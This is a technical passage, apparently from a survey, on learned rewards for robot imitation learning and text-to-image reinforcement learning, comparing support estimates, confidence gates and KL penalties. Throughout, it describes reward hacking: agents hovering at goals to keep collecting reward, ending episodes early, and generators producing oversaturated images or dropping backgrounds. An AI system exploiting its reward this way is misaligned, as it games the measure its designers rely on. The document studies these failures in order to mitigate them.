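Comparing reward models reveals a problem only where their scores differ. Another check is to measure how closely the robot's situation resembles the demonstrations, regardless of the task reward. Researchers developed most of these measures for imitation learning, where resemblance is the only reward. Some later methods combine resemblance with a second learned reward or use it to decide when to reward progress.

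### Predicting a random network

If a robot had only a few possible actions, a reward of 1 inside the expert's support and 0 outside it would be enough to teach imitation. But with continuous movements, a robot exploring at random would almost never find the rewarded action. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a reward that falls gradually as behavior moves away from the demonstrations.

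The method uses two neural networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce the outputs of f on the demonstrated states and actions. Its error on any other state and action is

L(s, a) = ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖²,

and the reward is

r(s, a) = exp(−σ L(s, a)),

with σ chosen so that the demonstrations mostly earn close to 1. The outputs of f have nothing to do with the task. They are useful because f̂ can match them only where it has had data to learn from.

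A simplified version of the cloth task shows why. Suppose the robot's state after the grasp consists of the distance x that the gripper has traveled and the gap g between the gripper and the corner of the cloth, both in centimeters. The random function is 3x + 2g. In every demonstration the gripper holds the cloth, so g is always zero. A linear predictor that starts with both weights at zero learns the weight of 3 on x, but its weight on g stays at zero, so its squared error is (2g)². With σ = 1, the reward is 0.96 for a gap of 1 millimeter, 0.02 for a gap of 1 centimeter, and practically zero when the gripper hovers well above a flat cloth.

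If the random weight on g had been zero, the error would have been zero for any gap. Wang and colleagues give the network many outputs so that at least one is likely to register each kind of departure. A powerful enough training algorithm could also recover f exactly and make the error zero everywhere, but this didn't happen in their experiments.

In tests without images, using four expert trajectories per task, the method matched or beat two other imitation methods on four of five simulated movement tasks. The exception was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. On two tasks, the policy had to start from behavior cloning to learn well. In a driving simulator with a single human demonstration, the learned policies covered an average distance of 4,825 without a collision on a track of length 7,485, compared with 1,033 for behavior cloning. The reward was close to zero in collisions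 and near-collisions, which looked nothing like the demonstration. The driving runs also included a penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstrated behavior.

### Disagreement among cloned policies

An ensemble can also measure support if its members are policies instead of reward models. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) trains several policies on the same demonstrations by behavior cloning. These policies should choose similar actions in situations the demonstrations cover and different ones elsewhere. Reinforcement learning then trains another policy to avoid this disagreement, while a cloning loss keeps it close to the demonstrated actions.

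Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, used five cloned policies, each trained on a random resample of the demonstrations. If Σ(s) is the covariance of the five actions they propose in state s, the uncertainty about taking action a is

u(s, a) = aᵀ Σ(s) a.

The reward is +1 if u(s, a) is at or below q and −1 if it is above, where q is the 98th percentile of u over the expert's actions. About 2% of the expert's steps would therefore receive −1.

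When steering is the only action, u is a² times the variance of the five proposals. On a familiar road, the policies might propose 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, with a variance of 0.0002. On the grass, they might propose −0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.172. If q is 0.0005, any steering command within the allowed range of −1 to 1 earns +1 on the road. On the grass, a command of 0.5 gives u = 0.043 and earns −1, but a command of 0.05 gives u = 0.0004 and earns +1.

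In this formula, the uncertainty shrinks as the action gets smaller, and it is zero for an action of zero in any state. So a car that coasts straight ahead would always earn the full reward, even in a field. This follows from the arithmetic, but the experiments did not isolate its effect.

### A test with camera images

Petrazzini and Antonelo tested the method on CarRacing, a simulated game with a new track in every episode. The policy receives the last four overhead grayscale images and controls steering and a combined throttle and brake. A score of 900 usually counts as solving the game.

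They varied the number of demonstrations (one or 20) and the expert that supplied them. One expert often chose actions beyond the allowed range, which the simulator clipped, while the other always stayed within it. They also compared learners that sampled actions from a Gaussian distribution, which can produce actions outside the range, with learners that used a Beta distribution, which cannot. Each learner trained for about three million steps, alternating between disagreement updates and cloning updates.

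The table gives average scores over 100 test episodes in which the policies sampled their actions. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest ten-episode average score during training.

| Expert's actions | Demonstrations | Learner | Cloning alone | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 1 | Gaussian | 30 | 322 | 39 |
| Clipped | 1 | Beta | 216 | 348 | 143 |
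| Clipped | 20 | Gaussian | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| Clipped | 20 | Beta | 758 | 572 | 241 |
| Within range | 1 | Gaussian | 75 | 341 | 184 |
| Within range | 1 | Beta | 161 | 200 | 99 |
| Within range | 20 | Gaussian | 137 | 720 | 240 |
| Within range | 20 | Beta | 794 | 738 | 267 |

With one demonstration, the best checkpoint always beat cloning. But choosing that checkpoint required the game's true score, which the method is supposed to work without. By the end of training, five of the eight policies, including all four Beta learners, were worse than the cloned policies they started from. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward did not stop the decline. Each configuration had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

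During the first thousand steps of training, the Beta learners' reward stayed near +1 most of the time, even when the car was driving badly or leaving the track. Petrazzini and Antonelo explain that such a constant reward gives the learner little information about which actions are better, while the updates keep moving it away from the cloned policy. The reward failed to distinguish bad driving from good, unlike in ordinary exploitation, where it would favor bad driving. The Gaussian learners' reward crossed the threshold more often, perhaps partly because their larger actions increase u.

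An earlier comparison, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), also found mixed results. It tested seven imitation methods on four simulated robots, giving each method the same tuning budget. Random Expert Distillation and the disagreement reward both did worse than plain cloning on three robots and better on the fourth. But the paper's version of the disagreement method left out the cloning updates, which may have weakened it.

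### When the reward affects how long an episode lasts

A support reward accumulates over time, so its sign matters. Suppose every step costs 0.1 because the robot is slightly uncertain. An episode of 100 steps then costs 10, while crashing after ten steps costs only 1. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (2024) reports that agents trained on a pure uncertainty penalty did learn to end episodes early. Its solution is the reward

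r_i = −α(u_i − ū_i),

where u_i is the ensemble's standard deviation at step i, ū_i is a running average of earlier values, and α sets the scale. The agent earns reward when it is less uncertain than it has recently been, and the rewards average out to about zero.

When rewards are never negative, an agent can collect more by prolonging the episode, so it may stay near the goal without finishing the task.

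### Multiplying a learned reward by a support estimate

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the support estimate to discount another learned reward. In adversarial imitation, a discriminator network learns to tell the policy's behavior from the expert's, and the policy earns reward for behavior that passes as the expert's. If D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the policy, the combined reward is

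r(s, a) = exp(−σ L(s, a)) × (1 − D(s, a)).

Far from the demonstrations, the discriminator has little expert data and may give high rewards by accident. The first factor is close to zero there, so the product is too. Adding the two terms instead of multiplying them would keep the accidental reward, and in preliminary experiments the sum worked noticeably worse.

The product of the Random Expert Distillation and adversarial rewards was tested on six simulated movement tasks, using only every twentieth step of the expert's trajectories. With so little data, Random Expert Distillation alone did poorly. It scored about zero on HalfCheetah, where the product scored 4,632 and the adversarial reward alone scored 4,510. On a simulated humanoid, the product averaged 10,590 with a standard deviation of 52 between test runs. The adversarial reward alone averaged 10,133 with a standard deviation of 1,859,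 because the robot occasionally fell. These results are for the best of five training runs per method.

Multiplying the adversarial reward by the support estimate also reduced hovering in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Wang and colleagues collected ten human demonstrations and made every episode run to its time limit. Spacecraft trained on the adversarial reward alone sometimes hovered at the goal to keep collecting reward. The average score was 170 with the usual adversarial reward, −69 with the version limited to the range 0 to 1, and 257 with the support estimate included, close to the human's 254. In the demonstrations, the pilot switched off the engines after touching down, so doing the same had high support. However, the policy still alternated between hovering and landing during training.

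The same multiplication could apply to a learned visual reward. In the cloth example, hovering scored 0.9 and a fold 0.6. If their support estimates were 0.02 and 0.95, the products would be 0.018 and 0.57, so folding would earn the robot more reward. However, Wang and colleagues used positions and other simulator readings in their experiments, and support is harder to estimate accurately from camera images.

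### Large latent spaces

Robot learning often compresses observations into a latent space, where a trained network represents each one as a list of several hundred numbers. In *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, Li, Huang and Su (2025) warn that plain distillation may struggle when this space is large or when the policy starts out far from the expert's behavior. In both cases, nearly all of the policy's early actions can have large prediction errors. Lowering σL from 25 to 20 raises the reward from about 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, a change too small to learn from.

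Their solution trains a second predictor on the policy's own recent behavior. In simplified form, the reward is

R = σ(0.2 b_π − 0.8 b_E),

where b_E is the error of the predictor trained on the expert and b_π is the error of the predictor trained on the policy. (Both include a correction for how often a state and action have occurred.) The policy still earns more for resembling the expert, but it also earns a small bonus for behavior it hasn't tried much. Because the formula has no exponential, large errors don't flatten the reward.

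Adding the second predictor sped up learning on simple tasks and improved results on complex ones. With 100 demonstrations per task, the method succeeded in 81% to 99% of trials on six simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 2% to 58% for cloning. It also learned three movement tasks from images. The same reward failed completely when computed on high-dimensional raw observations instead of in the latent space. Support-weighted imitation failed on a high-dimensional walking task.

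Two other methods measure likeness to expert video directly. VIPER trains a video-prediction model on recordings of experts and rewards each new frame according to its probability under that model. Diffusion Reward gives higher reward when a video model is more certain about what comes next. Neither reward measures success, and a robot that stands still also produces very predictable frames. In the simulated experiments with DiTaR, adding either one to the true reward lowered success.

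### Matching clips to one demonstration

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, track progress by measuring the similarity between video clips, and withhold reward when the match is doubtful. Their Reference-Anchored Reward Model compares two five-frame clips and returns a similarity score g. It learns from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data. It is trained to score two clips high if they come from the same part of a video, and low if they come from different parts or different videos, or if one is played backwards. The reversed clips teach it to distinguish folding from unfolding.

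For a new task, RARM needs one successful demonstration, which it divides into overlapping reference clips r_1, …, r_M. Each clip gets a progress value π_j between 0 and 1 according to its position in the video. During training, RARM computes the reward for the robot's latest clip c_t in three steps.

1. RARM compares c_t with every reference clip and picks the best match, j*. The robot can therefore move at a different speed from the demonstrator, or pause.
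2. It checks whether the match is good enough. The threshold for clip j is

δ_j = max_k g(r_j, r_k) − 0.5,

which is the best score the clip gets within its own demonstration, minus a fixed allowance.

3. If the match passes and π_{j*} is higher than any progress recorded so far in the episode, RARM updates the progress and pays a reward of 1. Otherwise it pays nothing and the recorded progress stays the same.

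Here is an invented episode with four clips:

| Progress of best match | Match score | Threshold | Progress so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The second clip could show a gripper over the far corner of a cloth that is still flat. It resembles the end of the demonstration more than any other part, but not closely enough to pass.

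Even a confident false match would add little reward, because RARM gives a reward of 1 for any advance, whether from 0.3 to 0.4 or from 0.3 to 0.9. A robot that jumps straight to the final pose therefore collects a single reward instead of the many it would collect by passing through all the stages. With VIP's reward, a robot could skip the fold and still collect much of the total.

### How well the gate worked

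Yang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on nine simulated tasks, four short and five long, with five runs per task. RARM gave the highest overall success rate of the rewards they compared, which included Robometer. Every policy also received the simulator's true success signal, so a policy gains less by exploiting the learned reward.

They also trained a real two-armed robot on four tasks. They started from π₀, a general policy that turns images and instructions into movements, and steered it with DSRL while keeping it frozen. The table gives successes in 30 trials after 90 practice episodes.

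| Task | Before training | True success only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Part of RARM's advantage on the shirt task comes from rewarding partial progress, because a robot that almost never completes a three-stage fold learns little from a reward given only for complete folds. Robometer also scores partial progress, but on the handover task it did much worse than the true reward alone.

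To see how the reward models score failure, Yang and colleagues compared successful and failed cloth-folding rollouts. For every model, they added one point each time its estimate reached a new high, then divided the total for failed rollouts by the total for successful ones.

| Reward model | Failure total ÷ success total |
|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| RoboDopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
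| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without its threshold | about 1.89 |

Without the threshold, RARM gave the failure almost twice as much reward as the success, a worse result than any other model's. The similarity scores alone were evidently unreliable as a reward, and the improvement came from the threshold.

These ratios come from paired example rollouts on one task, and Yang and colleagues present them as a qualitative comparison. The ratios show that the gate can withhold reward from a failed fold, but not how often it does so, even for cloth. They also depend on the reward rule, which differs from the one the other models normally use and counts every upward fluctuation in a noisy estimate as progress. A ratio of 0.50 may also be fair if the failed rollout completed some of the fold before going wrong.

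More direct evidence for the gate comes from two of the simulated tasks. Removing its threshold lowered success, and so did making the threshold so strict that the robot rarely received any reward.

### Confidence from the gap between two scores

A reward model can express confidence without measuring resemblance to a demonstration. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small model to score camera images for a given instruction. It learned from pairs of images labeled with the simulator's own reward, and the data included random movements as well as expert ones. The gap between two scores gives the probability that the first state is better than the second:

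P(state 1 better than state 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)/τ)).

A gap equal to τ means 73% confidence, and a gap of 3τ means 95%. After Krack and colleagues fitted τ, the probabilities were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points on new recordings of the training tasks. A more flexible correction reduced the error to 0.1 points.

This accuracy may not carry over to other tasks. The model ranked 51% of pairs correctly on closing a drawer, a task it had not trained on, compared with 93% on the training tasks. Krack and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulator's reward for that task, which is zero almost everywhere until the drawer closes.

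In reinforcement learning, they kept the true reward for success and added γφ(s′) − φ(s), rather than using the confidence estimate to withhold reward. Here φ is the model's score, s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount factor. This term leaves the best policy unchanged, even if φ is wrong, because the added terms cancel over an episode. But the guarantee holds only if the score depends on the full state, and images may not show all of it. The method also needs a reliable success signal, which a project that relies on a learned visual reward may not have.

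### Novelty is not error

Withholding reward from unfamiliar behavior makes sense if most departures from the demonstrations are mistakes. That was largely true on the driving track, where the unfamiliar states included collisions. But an unfamiliar action can also be an improvement. For example, a robot might learn to release the cloth a centimeter early so that the corner drops neatly into place. In the random-function example, that gap would remove 98% of the reward for the step, just as it would if the robot had lost its grip.

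RARM allows more variation. When Yang and colleagues knocked the simulated arm 10 centimeters off course during an episode, success on the long tasks fell only from 96% to 79%, and a displacement of 20 centimeters lowered it to 48%. RARM did better than the alternatives at every distance. This shows that the robot can return to the demonstrated route. But a better strategy that skips half of the reference clips earns about half as many rewards, and one that matches none of them earns none. Yang and colleagues leave covering distinct strategies to future work. A true reward for success can make up for the lost rewards, as it could in their simulations. Krack and colleagues raise a similar objection to rewards learned from demonstrations alone, which tie the robot to one solution and are undefined elsewhere.

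Conversely, a failure can resemble the demonstrations. Whether a support estimate detects a wrong-object failure depends on how much the object's identity changes the estimate's inputs. Sometimes the demonstrations include the failure. In the stacking task that Luo and colleagues used, half of the demonstrations showed the decoy cube being stacked, so a support estimate trained on all of them should give a decoy stack full credit.

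RARM takes no written instruction, so only the reference video indicates which object to use. In one simulated task, Yang and colleagues replaced that video with one showing an object of a different color, shape and texture, and the robot still learned the task about as well. This helps engineers who lack a matching video, but a model that ignores an object's appearance may also fail to detect when the robot is using the wrong one.

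None of these experiments on support estimates and confidence gates tested wrong-object failures. Yang and colleagues report only success rates for their real tasks, not types of failure. The closest example is the Beta learners in CarRacing, whose reward stayed high while the car drove badly, but a car leaving the track is a different problem from a robot choosing the wrong drawer.

Robometer's success threshold works much like a confidence gate. In the drawer rollouts from Luo and colleagues, failures involving the wrong object passed this threshold more often than successes did.

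## Penalizing only uncertain samples: results from image generators

The gates in the previous section control when the policy receives a reward. A gate can also control when a KL penalty applies, and the main test of this comes from text-to-image generators. Like the diffusion policies on the drawer task, most of these generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. A reward model scores the finished picture, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring pictures more likely.

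Image generators are a useful comparison because training samples are easy to produce. A training run on the drawer task used 5,040 simulated episodes, while one of the experiments below generated 3,840 images in each of 300 iterations, or about 1.15 million in total.

Image generators also differ from robots in that they produce a single final image with no physical dynamics, so no grasp can slip and no object can end up out of place between actions. A generator's reference model has learned from a vast collection of images, whereas a robot's demonstration policy may have learned from ten demonstrations, so the reference model covers far more good behavior.

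### Rewards and held-out metrics

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, developed a training method that many later experiments adopted. It applies GRPO to groups of images for the same prompt, with each denoising step as an action. The KL penalty compares the new and original networks at each step, as the distance measure for the drawer policies did. Two of their rewards recur below:

- GenEval uses an object detector to check whether the picture contains the right objects in the right number, colors and positions.
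- The text reward uses a text-recognition program to read the words in the picture. It equals 1 minus the number of character edits needed to correct them, divided by the length of the requested text. A sign that reads OPEM instead of OPEN scores 0.75.

Neither reward measures whether the picture looks good. Researchers use held-out metrics, which are scores that training did not optimize, to look for exploitation. Most of these metrics come from networks trained to predict which pictures people prefer, so they are imperfect too.

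### What exploitation looks like

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that generators trained on GenEval alone produced the requested objects, but the backgrounds became simple or disappeared. Training on human-preference rewards instead led to recurring styles, colors and visual templates.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on Janus-Pro, a generator that builds a picture piece by piece instead of by removing noise. HPS, a preference reward, produced vivid, oversaturated images. An object-detection reward produced plain scenes with the object in the center. Every reward tested, including HPS and object detection combined, also left structural errors such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

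To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one containing such errors. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Aesthetic, a network that rates how attractive a picture is, scored the clean one higher in only 42% of pairs. ImageReward, which predicts human preference from the picture and prompt together, did so in 68%, counting ties as half. GARDO also uses Aesthetic and ImageReward to estimate uncertainty.

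### How GARDO chooses what to penalize

*GARDO* starts from the idea that a KL penalty is only needed for images that the reward overrates, and that it slows learning everywhere else. The method, which has the same name, ranks the images in each batch by the trained reward R̃ and separately by Aesthetic and ImageReward. An image's win rate under a scorer is the share of the batch that it beats:

w(y_i) = (1/B) Σ_{j≠i} 1{ y_i > y_j },

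where B is the number of images. Its uncertainty is its win rate under the trained reward minus its average win rate under the two other scorers, R̂₁ and R̂₂:

U(x_i) = w(R̃(x_i)) − ½ [ w(R̂₁(x_i)) + w(R̂₂(x_i)) ].

The KL penalty then applies only to the images with the highest uncertainty, initially the top 10%.

Here is an invented batch of five pictures of a shop sign, trained on the text reward:

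| Picture | Text reward | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect text, blurred street | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| One small error, realistic street | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Two errors, realistic street | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Half the letters wrong, attractive shop | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Unreadable text, dull shop | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The middle columns show win rates. If the gate takes one picture in five, it penalizes the blurred street and leaves the others alone.

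GARDO uses ranks, so its scorers don't need a common scale, a requirement that was a problem for reward ensembles. The disagreement penalty lowers the reward whenever scores differ, but GARDO flags an image only when the trained reward ranks it higher than the other scorers do. A flagged image keeps its full reward, and the KL term pulls the generator back toward the reference for that image.

However, because the uncertainties are based on ranks, they always add up to zero in a batch without ties. The gate can therefore identify the most uncertain images but can't detect a problem shared by the whole batch. If every image loses its background, for example, the rankings may not change. GARDO does adjust the share of penalized images when the average uncertainty leaves its range over the past 20 epochs, but under the formula only ties can change that average.

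The gate also depends on the other scorers being right where the trained reward is wrong. Aesthetic preferred the flawed picture in most of the pairs that Hong and colleagues collected, so the gate may miss many structural errors. On the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward both scored opening the wrong drawer about as highly as success. Using one to check the other would have given these failures an uncertainty near zero.

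### Results on held-out metrics

These are the results after 2,000 steps of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval. PickScore and HPSv3 are preference scores, and diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
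| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Gate and reference resets | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The full method adds a bonus for diversity. When an image's advantage is positive, the method multiplies that advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group.

*GARDO* also reports Aesthetic and ImageReward as held-out metrics, but the table leaves them out because the gate uses them. On the more independent scores, the gate and resets recovered a little over 60% of the loss in HPSv3 without lowering GenEval. The diversity bonus brought further gains, though PickScore and HPSv3 still ended slightly below the original model's scores. The comparison doesn't separate the gate from the resets, so we can't tell from it how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

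A penalty on every image preserved quality best but slowed learning. It also held generators back in a counting test, where they trained on prompts with one to nine objects and then had to draw ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, a generator trained with a strong uniform penalty 9%, one trained without a penalty 28%, and one trained with GARDO 38%.

### What a moving reference leaves fixed

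GARDO replaces its reference with the current generator whenever the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001, and at least every 100 steps, so a 2,000-step run has about 20 or more resets. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, which lets the generator keep improving instead of being held near its starting point.

The resets also remove any limit on the total distance from the original model. For Gaussian steps with a fixed spread, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. Twenty moves in the same direction, each just reaching the threshold, would produce a divergence of 0.04 from the original model, or 400 times the threshold.

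As with the resets in language models, K rounds of ideal optimization have the same effect as one round with a penalty of weight β/K toward the original model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that this cumulative effect can worsen exploitation.

Suppose 1% of the original model's images have a blurred background, the reward overrates them by 0.1, and β = 0.1. Each round then multiplies the odds of a blurred background by e, so these images make up 2.7% of the output after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Each round's distribution diverges from its reference by at most about 0.12 nats, but the total divergence from the original model reaches 4.6 nats.

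GARDO departs from this ideal because it resets its reference before training converges and penalizes only some images. Still, the reference is a recent version of the generator, so we need measurements to tell whether the images stay near the original ones. On the text task, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between 600 and 1,400 steps, while HPSv3 fell slowly from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03.

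### Keeping a fixed anchor

Zhu and colleagues use a moving reference too, but they add a separate penalty toward the original model, which never moves. The strength of this penalty depends on the raw reward of each image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

β̂(x) = r(x) β_init.

With β_init = 0.08, the value used for GenEval, an image that scores 0.25 has a penalty weight of 0.02 and one that scores 1 has the full 0.08. The generator can therefore change quickly where its images score poorly, but the penalty weight increases as scores approach the top of the scale, where exploitation is most likely.

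This needs no other reward models, but it doesn't estimate uncertainty. A picture with perfect text and a realistic street gets the same penalty weight as one with perfect text and no street.

The anchor is the original model with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Without guidance, the original model is much weaker, so regularizing strongly toward it would make the images worse.

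The trained generator reached 0.93 on GenEval, and its PickScore rose from 22.34 to 22.48. On the text task, it reached 0.92 with a PickScore of 22.40. DiffusionNFT, a competing method with a moving reference and no such anchor, reached 0.97 on the text task, but its PickScore fell to 20.53. Some of the PickScore gap between the two methods may come from DiffusionNFT's higher text reward.

Updating the moving reference faster sped up learning but made the divergence from the original model large and unstable. In the example images, scenes collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. Scaling the penalty by the reward sped up training with little visible loss of quality. Zhu and colleagues show this with learning curves and sample pictures, but they did not score quality separately.

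Another kind of fixed anchor uses training images instead of a reference model. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), DDRL adds a penalty α KL(p_data ‖ π), where p_data is the distribution of those images. A behavior-cloning loss has the two distributions in the same order, so both penalize new kinds of images only weakly if the policy still generates the old ones.

### Does KL only change the timescale?

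Liang, Zhang and Yang challenge the value of the KL penalty. They found that a penalty toward the original model slowed the rise in reward, but that runs with and without it showed similar exploitation once they reached comparable rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long exploitation takes to appear.

Their evidence for this is qualitative. They don't report the penalty weight, the reward level at which they compared the runs, or any held-out scores for the comparison, so readers can't tell how strong the penalty was or how similar the images were.

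Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. They trained penalized runs for longer until these matched the unpenalized reward. Zhu and colleagues list the resulting scores:

| Run | Trained reward | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
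| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

The original model's scores on metrics such as PickScore differ from those reported with GARDO, so scores should be compared only within one table. At nearly the same trained reward, the penalized generators scored higher on all three metrics, although their Aesthetic score still fell below the original model's.

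*dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports that runs with and without a KL penalty both reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps, and that the penalized run did significantly better on most other rewards. The penalty therefore didn't slow training, and a change in training speed alone can't explain the result.

### Training on several rewards

Liang, Zhang and Yang prefer to add rewards that counteract each other. When they trained on both HPS and GenEval, the requested objects remained and the scenes became richer. Combining the rewards delayed exploitation and made it milder, but shortcuts could still become dominant after enough training, so they also recommend early stopping.

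Adding rewards also slows progress on each one. When trained on GenEval alone, their version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached a GenEval score of 0.98. It reached 0.92 after the same number of iterations with equal weights on GenEval, HPS and a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt. HPS ended at 0.31, compared with 0.36 when they trained on it alone. Some of the delay in exploitation could therefore come from weaker optimization of each reward.

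*GARDO* includes a similar comparison. A generator trained on a weighted sum of the text reward, Aesthetic and ImageReward was slower to learn to write text than one that used Aesthetic and ImageReward only to measure uncertainty.

A mixture of rewards also cannot correct an error that all of them share. Hong and colleagues give this as the reason structural errors survived training on HPS and object detection together. They built another reward by asking a general vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts, and used about 200 labeled images to improve the question's wording automatically. The reward was higher for the clean picture in 80% of their pairs. Adding it to the HPS and object-detection rewards raised the average realism grade given by GPT-4o from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetics grade from 0.60 to 0.52. As with the outcome verifier on the drawer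 task, the improvement came from a reward that could detect the error.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers compare the runs. After 2,000 steps in the GARDO experiments, the uniformly penalized generator had much better held-out scores than the unpenalized one, but its GenEval score had reached only 0.81, compared with 0.95 without the penalty. With more training, it might have lost quality too. Comparisons after equal training are therefore consistent with the claim that the KL penalty only delays the loss of quality, and comparisons at equal reward are a stricter test.

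How the runs compare depends on the metric, even when their rewards are nearly equal. *GARDO* also reports runs with DiffusionNFT, in which the generator reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 steps without a penalty and 0.90 in 1,200 steps with one.

| Metric | Original model | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 5.66 | 10.04 |
| Aesthetic | 5.07 | 4.23 | 4.55 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 11.78 | 13.70 |

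The penalty prevented the damage entirely as measured by HPSv3, but the two runs had lost 46% and 37% of the original model's diversity, and their pictures might well look similar to a viewer. Liang, Zhang and Yang looked at features such as missing backgrounds, which may barely affect an average preference score.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the exponential tilt keeps the passing images for a prompt in their original proportions, like the accepted answers in the multiplication example. This suggests that a penalty should preserve those proportions. Suppose plain backgrounds appear in 15% of the original images but in 20% of those that pass, because the detector finds objects more easily against them. As the penalty weakens, their share rises from 15% toward 20%, but no higher. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective prevents the generator from removing every background, because a passing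 image earns the same reward with or without one.

An ideal KL penalty therefore preserves features that the reward ignores, but it does not prevent errors that raise the reward. If a blank background scored higher than a detailed one, blank backgrounds would become more common as β fell. Both findings could hold if the preference scores in Liu's experiments mostly reflect ignored features, while the shortcuts that Liang, Zhang and Yang saw earned extra reward. However, their GenEval reward was pass or fail, so this explanation would require either that the original model's passing images already had plain backgrounds or that training departed from the ideal. Neither study tested this explanation.

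One possible difference is how engineers implement the penalty. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that it usually compares the two networks' denoising steps, not the images they produce. It can therefore penalize changes that leave the finished images the same, much as most of the drawer policies' KL divergence was unrelated to which drawer opened.

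Passaro and colleagues keep the usual penalty and add a reward that depends on the whole set of generated images:

r_eff(x; p) = r(x) + λ r_R(x; p),

where p is the generator's current distribution. In one version, r_R is lower for an image that resembles the others made for the same prompt, so another plain background earns less once plain backgrounds are common. Other versions penalize differences between the generated images as a group and those of the original model. They compared methods at matched reward, because a less optimized generator would otherwise look safer than it is. Their method increased diversity by up to 29% over generators with a tuned KL penalty, with equal or less drift from the original model.
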